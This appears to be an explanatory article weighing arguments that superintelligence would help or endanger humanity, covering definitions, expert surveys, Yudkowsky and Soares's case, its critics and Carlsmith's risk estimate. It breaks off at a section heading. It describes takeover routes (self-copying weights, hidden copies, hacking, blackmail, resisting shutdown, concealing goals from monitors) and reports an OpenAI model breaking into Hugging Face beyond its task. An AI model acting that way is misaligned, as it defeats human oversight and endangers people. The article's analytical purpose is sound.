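# Would superintelligence benefit or endanger humanity? The arguments, the forecasts and how to test them

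## What the question asks

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task. No such system exists yet, although several AI companies say they intend to build one. Some people who study AI expect superintelligence to bring longer and richer lives, some expect it to cause human extinction, and many expect a mixture of benefits and harms or think the prospect is remote.

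The dispute dates back at least to the 1960s, when the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine". His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965) opens by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. Good thought it would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*). In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines, about half called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016)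 describes Michie's poll and reports the pair's own survey from 2012 and 2013, which drew 170 answers from 549 invited experts.

### Definitions of superintelligence and AGI

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, use a similar standard in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, quotes two of their descriptions: a machine that exceeds "every human at almost every mental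 task", and one "smarter than humanity collectively".

Those two descriptions set very different standards. A large organisation can do things that none of its members can, so a machine might outperform every individual and still lose to a research institute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, uses the collective comparison. It describes a superintelligence that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that finishes perhaps ten times sooner. The report specifies 2010 technology because better tools make people more capable. Without a fixed date, people could count as matching a superintelligence by building one and giving it the task.

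Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means an AI system about as capable as skilled humans across most cognitive work, though exact definitions differ, and Genewein and colleagues require only the ability of the median human. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat AGI as a family of concepts that includes systems that do most economically valuable work at human level, systems that equal the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, and AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of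 labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. Some writers would drop the term. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, doubt that humans are general in the first place.

A system that is superhuman in only one field is neither an AGI nor a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues exclude both AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

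The AI of 2026 is harder to classify. Genewein and colleagues credit it with proving that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and with a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups. Its competence elsewhere is uneven. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% on a test of ten cognitive domains and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Models current at the time did well at mathematics and general knowledge but poorly at long-term memory storage and speed. Stronger models have come out since, but in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (September 2026), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. Darrell West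 of the Brookings Institution named multitasking as a skill in which people still lead. Neither gave a measurement to support their judgement.

Suppose, then, that a system proves famous theorems and still fails at some ordinary tasks. The definitions sort it differently:

| Definition | Compared with | Range of tasks | Does the system qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, ultraintelligent machine | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | No, if a clever person beats it at even one |
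| Bostrom, superintelligence | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | Only if its failures fill very few domains |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, superintelligence | Every human | Almost every mental task | Only if its failures are a tiny share of tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues, superintelligence | Large groups of experts | Virtually all tasks and domains | No, unless it also outperforms whole research fields nearly everywhere |
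| Genewein and colleagues, AGI | The median human | Most cognitive tasks | Quite possibly |

Genewein and colleagues call current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough even for AGI. That judgment is easy while failures are common, but as they become rare, "almost every" and "virtually all" will be hard to apply because neither phrase specifies a number. The label AGI already has this problem. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, suggested some models have reached a kind of AGI because the company's model, Claude, writes code about as well as its best engineers. But coding is only one skill, and Amodei has a commercial interest in the claim because Anthropic sells Claude.

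AI could harm or benefit people before anyone calls it AGI or superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues point out that systems short of AGI could still be dangerous in cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion. They also distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is widely used, and when it measurably changes society. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into higher productivity across the sector. Software spreads faster, but a delay could still matter, because a superintelligence still running only in its developer's data centre might endanger people before it had benefited many of them.

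### The outcomes that "benefit" and "endanger" may name

Each of the two verbs covers several quite different futures.

- Extinction: every human dies.
- Mass death with survivors. Some forecasting surveys use "global catastrophe" for the death of more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period.
- Loss of control with survivors. People live on, but AI systems make the decisions that shape the future and nobody can take the power back. It might happen in a sudden takeover, or gradually, as AI replaces people in the economy and in government.
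- Concentrated power. The AI obeys its owners, and a few people or one state can dictate to everyone else.
- Longer lives, through new drugs and faster medical research.
- Wealth. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold each year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.
- Satisfaction: people find their lives good. Health and money help with this and do not guarantee it.

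"Existential catastrophe" means human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A tyranny that never ended could therefore count, but a plague that killed a billion people would not if the survivors recovered.

A single future can hold several of these outcomes at once. For example, a company might build a superintelligence that does what the company wants, cures most cancers and makes nearly everyone richer, but also lets the company's directors overrule any government. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, warns of such a future in a post that CBS News quotes, saying that superintelligences under control would obey "a tiny handful of people". Outcomes can also come one after another. Decades of cures could precede a loss of control, and even extinction would rule out the other outcomes only from the day it happened.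 The same skill may also help or harm. Mitchell counts drug design among the upsides of AI, while Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, speaks of "very nasty viruses" in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Müller and Bostrom handled mixed outcomes by asking for an overall judgment. Their respondents imagined machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, then divided 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, they gave 24% to the best category and 18% to the worst. Respondents who expected humanity to become rich but powerless had to decide whether that was good on balance, so two people who expected the same events could give different answers.

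### Arguments, scenarios, predictions and forecasts

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion." Designing machines is an intellectual activity, and an ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at all intellectual activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on. A critic has to deny a premise or find a gap. The most obvious place to look for a gap is the last step, which assumes that further improvements stay within reach, however hard each becomes to find. In the same paper, Good also forecast that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. None was built by then, which counts against his timing but not his argument, since the argument doesn't depend on when such a machine is built.

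Scenarios are stories about how events could unfold. Climate scientists use them routinely, and the UN's climate panel, the IPCC (2023), calls them "neither predictions nor forecasts" in the preface to a workshop report. Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters on a story about a fictional AI named Sable. It secretly copies its own weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), gains access to biological laboratories, starts a pandemic, improves itself into a superintelligence and covers the Earth with power plants. Each added detail makes such a story easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a story has seven steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole story has a chance of 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21%. The ending may be more probable than that, because other routes could lead to it. Kraus objects that nobody in the story tests Sable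 properly and that its world has no meaningful AI regulation. This is a good objection to the story, but it damages the underlying argument only if every route to disaster requires the same carelessness.

A prediction states that something will happen, without giving a probability. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a conditional prediction that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. It includes no date for when superintelligence will be built. A probabilistic forecast gives the probability of an event, preferably with a deadline. For example, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

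Such a number usually expresses a degree of belief, since nobody can run the next decade a thousand times and count the disasters. A person who gives an event a 10% chance should regard $10 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Bayesian statisticians, including Good, start from such a belief and revise it as evidence comes in. Gizmodo reports that Good did not believe in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability, because no evidence can shift a belief held at exactly 0% or 100%.

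When new evidence arrives, the new odds of a claim equal the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% has odds of 1 to 9. If they then see news that they think is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, their odds become 2 to 9, or a chance of about 18%. Someone else may start from a different figure or think the news equally likely in both worlds, and the two can disagree without breaking any rule of probability.

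### The camps, and the news of September 2026

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion by what people expect to happen. Believers in "dominance" think the first state or company to build superintelligence will be able to control it and overpower everyone else. Believers in "extinction" expect AI just as powerful and nearly as soon, but think its makers will lose control of it. Believers in "replacement" expect AI to take over much human work without wiping people out or giving anyone military supremacy. This last camp is the most varied, and includes both enthusiasts and people who fear mass unemployment and manipulation. Many experts hedge between the camps. The scheme is an awkward fit for anyone who expects superintelligence to arrive soon, stay under control and bring widely shared gains.

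For most of its history, this question was debated mainly by specialists. It became headline news after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He accused the company and its rival OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". One post in his thread had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it two days later. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting an AI system's goals and conduct to match what people intend), publicly agreed about the danger. So did Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

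Business Today's *Machine vs. man* notes that Mrinank Sharma, a safety lead at Anthropic, had already resigned in February for reasons similar to Coxon's. By September, people giving such warnings could also cite an incident OpenAI had disclosed, in which one of its models, acting on its own and beyond its assigned task, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The warnings are good evidence of what some people inside the companies believe, but much weaker evidence of what a superintelligence would do. They still had political effects. On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips, replied that a slowdown would not happen.

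## The argument that superintelligence would endanger humanity

The best-known argument that superintelligence would end in disaster has five premises:

1. People can build a superintelligence with something like present methods.
2. Training does not reliably give an AI system the goals its makers intend.
3. Most goals give a capable system reasons to gain resources and resist correction.
4. A superintelligence that opposed humans would win.
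5. Humanity would get no second attempt.

If all five premises hold, building a superintelligence probably leads to human extinction or a permanent loss of control. A critic can block the argument by defeating any one of them. But that would not show that superintelligence is safe, since a dictator could misuse a perfectly obedient system.

Yudkowsky and Soares make this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* largely through stories and analogies, and others have had to extract the premises. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, reconstruct the book's argument as four claims that must all be true: superintelligence is reachable with current techniques, the resulting systems are not aligned with human survival, a misaligned superintelligence overpowers human oversight, and the first lethal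 failure is final. They treat power-seeking as part of the alignment claim, but the list above makes it a separate premise because some philosophers accept that AI may have the wrong goals and still doubt that it would seek power. Barrett and colleagues also note that the book's proposed treaty against developing superintelligence depends on two further claims, that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that governments must adopt it now. The book argues for these two claims much less fully than for the first four.

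### Superintelligence is reachable

Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level. MIRI's *The Problem* points out that the human brain evolved under constraints that engineers don't face. The birth canal, for example, limited the brain's size, because it can widen only so far before walking upright becomes difficult. Engineers can give an AI system ten times as much computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire.

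AI has already passed human ability quickly in Go. Within about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero (2017) passed every human player after three days of training, without studying any human games. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn by playing itself millions of times. Much of science and nearly all of politics give slower and less certain feedback.

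AI may become able to automate AI research. The MIRI treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites independent experts whose median dates for this range from 2028 to 2033. Scher and colleagues think AI systems doing AI research could then produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, a modern version of Good's intelligence explosion.

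Critics doubt that growth would accelerate in this way. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) surveys their work, including the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that such arguments rely on poorly supported assumptions about growth, and research on whether a shortage of computing power would hold progress back. Such a shortage can greatly limit how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a 100-day research project consists of 50 days of thinking and coding and 50 days of waiting for experiments to run on a fixed stock of chips. If AI did the thinking and coding ten times faster, the project would still take 55 days, more than half the original time.

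The danger argument still holds despite this objection, because it requires superintelligence to arrive but not to arrive explosively. Slow growth would postpone the danger and give people more time to prepare. The premise would be false only if a permanent barrier kept AI from reaching superintelligence. AI proved long-open conjectures in 2026, which makes it hard to argue that such a barrier lies at the human level, at least in mathematics. Barrett and colleagues judge that "capability scales with compute and data" has been true enough in the past, but they leave open whether it will stay true up to superintelligence.

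*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes another objection from a sceptic, Fearon, who asks how anyone can define superintelligence if people, by hypothesis, cannot yet conceive of it. The reply is that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. This is correct, but it gives no reason to think the threat is probable.

### Training does not reliably fix a system's goals

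The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a position on one axis doesn't fix the position on the other. The thesis implies that even a very intelligent machine wouldn't necessarily work out what is right and do it.

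In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith, who worked on existential risk at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives the example of an AI system built to lose at chess. Greater intelligence would make the system better at losing, but wouldn't lead it to conclude that it ought to win, or to reduce poverty instead. The system could learn exactly what people mean by "good" and still have no tendency to do good.

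The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how common they are. Intelligence and particular goals could still be strongly correlated in practice, a point Carlsmith credits to the philosopher David Chalmers. Perhaps intelligent agents tend to adopt cooperative goals because cooperation benefits them. Carlsmith takes this more seriously than the idea that agents will converge on certain goals because those goals are "intrinsically right", but notes that an AI much more powerful than humans might have little to gain by being nice to them. The thesis therefore removes a reason for comfort, but it gives no reason to expect bad goals. The argument bases that expectation on how developers train AI.

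Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing their goals line by line. They start with a neural network, which contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and improve it with a procedure called gradient descent. Each step measures how far the network's output falls short of a target, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the shortfall, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After a very large number of steps, the network performs well.

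This procedure scores what the network does, without direct access to why it does it. One system might help people because it values their welfare, and another because it aims for high ratings. If both give the same answers in training, they get the same score, and gradient descent does not favor either. They might act very differently once they could get high ratings without helping anyone. MIRI calls choosing the right target "outer alignment" and getting the system to adopt any chosen goal "inner alignment", and it considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem.

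The problem has appeared in small experiments. Barrett and colleagues cite work on CoinRun, a simple video game in which researchers trained an AI agent to reach a coin always placed at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, which earned just as much reward during training as seeking the coin. Whether this result carries over to large language models is disputed.

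MIRI's larger example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that spread genes, yet people do not spend their lives trying to spread theirs. They like sweet and fatty food, a taste that was a good guide to nutrition until they invented junk food. Similarly, training a system to be helpful might lead it to pursue things that only coincided with helpfulness during training. The difference would become visible once the system had more options.

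Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reject this analogy. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the question. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), they call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory untestable and argue that the analogy fails because gradient descent adjusts the network itself, while evolution can act on behaviour only through genes. The genome holds very little information compared with the brain, and none of what an animal learns during its life. Evolution is therefore like an engineer who designs a learning procedure and then lets it train a network without intervening, so it would be no surprise if that network ended up with strange motives.

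On this view, a better comparison is the way a human brain learns. Barnett and colleagues imagine a child who grows up in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral. The child will very probably come to think so too, and in that sense "You do get what you train for."

How closely evolution resembles gradient descent depends partly on how large a role learning within a lifetime plays in shaping people, which is unsettled. In an answer to CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm that then operates within a lifetime. He contrasts this view with that of a school of thought, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, that gives such learning a smaller role, and he places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to that school. If Pinker's school is right, genes shape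 human motives more directly, and evolution looks somewhat more like gradient descent.

MIRI concedes that deep learning is "much less random than natural selection", but replies that both processes find simple, workable solutions first and then build on them. Precision also doesn't ensure the right target, because a procedure that can adjust every weight will efficiently move the network towards higher scores, including by exploiting any flaw in the scoring. The example of the child also has a weakness, because children start with social instincts that evolution gave them, whereas a neural network starts from random numbers. However, language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which may give them values closer to human ones than an arbitrary mind would have.

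Kraus adds a difference between evolution and AI training that doesn't depend on the details of gradient descent. AI developers can watch training, pause it to run tests and change the process when the results are bad. Their tests are imperfect, because they cannot yet read a system's goals from its weights or test its behaviour in every situation, but nobody supervised evolution at all.

The analogy shows that optimising for one thing can produce a mind that wants other things. But it rests on a single case in which nobody was supervising, so it is weak evidence of how often this will happen with AI, or how harmful the unintended goals will be. It does not support Yudkowsky and Soares's much stronger conclusion that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

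### Most goals give reasons to gain resources and resist correction

Instrumental convergence is meant to explain why a superintelligence with a seemingly harmless goal, such as arranging pebbles, could still be dangerous. It is the claim that systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare such systems to drivers, who have many destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel. They expect the shared means for a superintelligence to include staying in operation, acquiring resources, improving its technology and preventing people from building a rival.

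MIRI imagines a system whose only goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. A person about to switch the system off is also an obstacle, because the system can't move the ball if it isn't running. An engineer who wants to give the system a different goal is another, because the altered system would leave the ball where it was. None of this requires fear, hatred or an instinct for survival. People could die because the system acted to stop them from interfering, or because it used land, energy or materials they needed to live.

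The example assumes that the system keeps pursuing its goal when something gets in the way. MIRI expects this of any AI that can carry out long and difficult tasks. The chess program Stockfish changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it, but keeps playing to win. A system that could run a large engineering project for a year would need similar persistence, and companies are trying to build such systems because customers will pay for them.

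Several philosophers think this premise proves less than it appears to. Money is useful for almost any human purpose, yet few people rob banks, because robbery is risky, there are usually easier ways to get what they want, and most people have other values that rule it out. Likewise, the usefulness of power to an AI system is not enough to show that the system would seek it, much less on a scale that disempowers humanity. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), Thorstad raises similar objections to attempts to prove mathematically that AI agents would tend to seek power, and concludes that the leading theorems fall short.

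In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the premise with decision theory, the study of rational choice. Gallow asks what a rational agent would tend to do if its basic desires were chosen at random, and finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, protect its existing desires and keep more options open later. These tendencies somewhat resemble what Bostrom predicted, but Gallow thinks they give at best weak support to the conclusion that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. Random desires would not all favour the same actions. An agent that wanted as few computers as possible to be running, for instance, would have a reason to shut itself down.

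Defenders of the argument can answer that no company will choose goals at random. Developers select systems that finish long tasks in the real world, and resources are useful for most such tasks. A system might also have many goals at once. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that cares about thousands or millions of strange things. If even one of those goals has no natural limit, the system can always use more resources.

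But the same reply helps the critics, because developers also select against theft, deception and disobedience. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that strong selection against visible power-seeking during training would "go a long way". Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say only that the shared means are useful for "almost any goal", and they grant in their supplement that a superintelligence could care deeply about people.

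In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives rewards for success. Barrett and colleagues accept, as a simplification that is true enough, that AI trained this way has a goal of seeking power. They reason that power helps with success, so rewarding success teaches power-seeking. This is too quick, because rewards reinforce the means that a system actually used in training, and a system that never had a chance to seize power was never rewarded for it. The premise is most convincing for a system with ambitious, long-range goals and a real opportunity to gain control, and much less convincing for one whose goals are short-term or include obeying the people in charge. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) accordingly treats misaligned goals and power-seeking as separate claims that each need their own evidence.

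### A superintelligence that opposed humans would win

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity fighting a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 fighting a modern army. The regiment would lose to weapons that work in ways it could not have guessed. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to think much faster than people and to copy itself within minutes.

Their supplement describes how such a system might proceed. It would avoid arousing suspicion while placing copies of itself on unmonitored computers. It would hire people who didn't know about one another for small, innocent-looking jobs, and gradually build its own factories and supply chains. It would remove humanity's ability to interfere only once these were in place. Carlsmith lists further routes to power, including hacking, earning or stealing money, blackmail, political manipulation and control of automated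 weapons.

The usual objection is that intelligence is not the same as power. Even Carlsmith, who is worried about AI takeover, calls the step from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial". New technology can require laboratories, workers and physical experiments, which a system cannot always speed up by thinking faster. Large projects, such as a chip factory costing billions of dollars, are also hard to hide. Kraus suggests that cheap AI models could continuously check a more powerful system's memory, messages and other output for signs of a plot.

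Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would need fewer experiments than people do. According to Kraus, they expect it to use simulations, extract more from existing data, and design its technology with enough margin for error to work despite uncertainty. This could save a lot of time, but nobody knows how much. The physical obstacles should also shrink as companies automate more factories, laboratories and weapons. A superintelligence that appeared today would depend on people to operate power stations, but one that appeared after decades of automation might not.

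Kraus points out that humanity might also have powerful allies, since billions of other highly capable AI agents could exist by the time a superintelligence does, and many of them might help people stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side either, and that the agents might agree to divide the world's resources among themselves. Kraus thinks that even imperfect alignment could prevent collusion on that scale. This part of the dispute therefore depends on how well training works. A single hostile system would face much stronger opposition if developers can make most AI systems trustworthy, but the extra systems would add to the danger if developers can make none of them trustworthy.

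Whether a superintelligence would win an open conflict with humanity depends partly on how superintelligence is defined. A system that plans and invents better than all of humanity together would very likely win, almost by definition. One that only outperforms each individual human might still lose to large organisations with their own AI.

### There is no second attempt

Engineers usually make technology safe by trying it, seeing what goes wrong and improving the next version. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers cannot rely on this method for superintelligence because of a gap between "before" and "after". Engineers can learn from their mistakes before, while the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. The "after" period begins once the AI is strong enough that it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". Engineers can test their methods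 only before that point, but the methods have to work on the first try after it.

Their supplement illustrates this with a co-worker named Bob, in a passage that commenters quote under the blog post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. Suppose you want to know whether Bob would be a good dictator of your country, so you make him pretend dictator of your town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can throw him out, so you learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army. Likewise, an AI system with hidden goals would have a reason to behave well until it could get away with behaving badly.

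Barnett and colleagues object that there is no sharp line between the time before AI could overpower humanity and the time after. No one could simply switch off Microsoft, for example, but Microsoft could not take over the world either. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage, in which the systems can resist control in some circumstances and not in others, and people can find and correct problems as they arise. If people used genetic engineering to make each generation a little more intelligent, the result might eventually be humans who could overpower everyone else, but it would be wrong to say that there had been only one try at making the process safe.

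They also appeal to experience. OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 (2018) and GPT-5 (2025), and Barnett and colleagues credit this to a long series of corrections after release rather than to a single solution to alignment. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, makes a related criticism. In a comment on the reply *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier withdraws an earlier, more extreme wording but maintains that the book's scenario makes sense only if there is a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it.

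Society could change how it develops and uses AI, as well as fix the systems themselves. Carlsmith expects serious AI accidents to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. Nuclear accidents led some countries to build far fewer reactors, and people have refrained from cloning humans mainly for ethical reasons. If AI systems stole money or seized infrastructure, people might contain each failure before it became catastrophic.

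One comment on the *Non-review* replies that gradual progress does not remove the gap: "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." Developers might catch a hundred scheming systems and improve their monitoring each time, but they would still not know whether the monitoring could catch a system that was actually able to take over, because they could not have tested it on one. If it failed, they would have no chance to improve it.

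Another commenter responds that a new setting is not always different in a way that matters. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. A system that has been waiting for an opportunity will behave differently when the opportunity comes, while one with no such hidden aim may carry on as before. The real disagreement therefore seems to be about whether dangerous aims would become apparent while the systems that had them were still weak enough to stop.

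In the discussion thread of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a critic of the book extends the story of Bob to argue that there would be warnings before a disaster. In this version, many Bobs start as interns and move up over time to run teams, a town and then a province. For none of this to produce a warning, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Early models would also have to give up their own chances so that a later model could take over, even though that model might have different goals. The critic expects failures of growing size along the way, so if disaster came, humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all".

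Developers could miss every warning sign. MIRI warns that training a system to stop showing dangerous thoughts may teach it to conceal them, so that an apparent fix makes the next problem harder to see. The speed of progress matters too. Developers could study many generations of models if ten years passed between the first AI able to cause serious local damage and the first able to defeat humanity, but perhaps only one if the interval were three months.

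Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can learn from human extinction and try again. But their conclusion also requires that lessons from smaller failures will not carry over to an AI that could take over. They support this assumption mainly with analogies, such as space probes whose faults appear only after launch. Their critics have better evidence, since developers have made AI systems more controllable by trial and error, but all of that evidence comes from systems that could not have taken over.

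### Carlsmith's calculation

In a report first made public in April 2021, Carlsmith divides the danger into six steps and estimates the probability that each happens by 2070, assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The AI systems he considers are less capable than a superintelligence. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

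| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in harmful ways, with total damage above $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
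| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six steps gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit the six steps exactly.

The two 40% figures reduce the total most. One is for the difficulty of building safe systems, where Carlsmith weighs developers' poor understanding of their systems' goals against the chance that ordinary testing would reveal most problems. The other is for a disaster growing until humans lose all power. The report stresses how far apart those two outcomes are, since people could recover from a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. The last step is not quite certain because AI systems might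 create a good future without humans in charge. Carlsmith even thinks that sharing power with AI may turn out to be right, but wants people to choose it deliberately.

Changing just two of the estimates can change the result greatly. Raising both of the 40% figures to 80% gives about 20.6%, while lowering both to 10% gives about 0.3%. Two people who held these views would agree on four of the six steps, yet one would consider catastrophe 64 times as likely as the other. The total can also rise as time passes. A reader who thought that the required systems were already affordable and that companies plainly wanted to build them could set the first two figures to 100%, which would raise the total to about 9.9% without any change of view about alignment.

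Carlsmith's result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, depending on whether he used low or high estimates for every step. He reported that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations most salient to him. In May 2022 he added a note to the report raising the overall probability to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the individual steps.

Carlsmith discusses three ways that multiplying a long list of probabilities can also mislead. First, people may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true. By step 5, for example, AI has already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage despite everyone's efforts, and someone who still pictures today's world will underestimate the chance of worse. Second, the answer can depend on the number of steps. A person who is reluctant to give any step more than 90% can reach at most 53% with six steps,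 and at most 28% if the same story is divided into twelve. Third, the product is a lower bound, because catastrophe could happen without all six steps. For instance, a laboratory might release a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive to build it. On the other hand, someone who estimates the overall probability directly can overlook how many things have to go wrong.

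In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland makes the deeper objection that the six steps describe how the world might fall into catastrophe, as if it would otherwise be safe. He prefers to ask how the world could reach a state in which catastrophe had become extremely unlikely. Soares has similarly suggested that there may be many separate paths to disaster. Under Lifland's framing, multiplying probabilities can lower the estimated chance of safety rather than of catastrophe. Suppose lasting safety required developers to solve alignment, every leading company to adopt the solution, and the solution to keep working as AI improved. If each had an 80% chance, given the ones before, the chance of safety would be 51%.

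The better description depends on whether safety or disaster would follow if nobody made a special effort, and multiplying probabilities cannot settle that. Carlsmith also mentions two doubts about the exercise. The first is that the scenario seems like "a very specific way things could go", and detailed visions of the future are usually wrong. The second is that most of the people Carlsmith discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

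## The argument that superintelligence would benefit humanity

The case for building superintelligence also has five premises:

1. A shortage of intelligence holds back progress on disease, poverty and energy.
2. Superintelligence would end that shortage.
3. The systems would stay under human control or share human values.
4. The gains would reach most people.
5. Delay costs lives.

The first four points imply that superintelligence would do a lot of good, and the fifth gives a reason to build it soon. Only the third directly contradicts the argument that superintelligence would endanger humanity. Someone can consistently believe that a superintelligence would be able to cure cancer but would kill everyone instead.

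### Intelligence as the limit on medical progress

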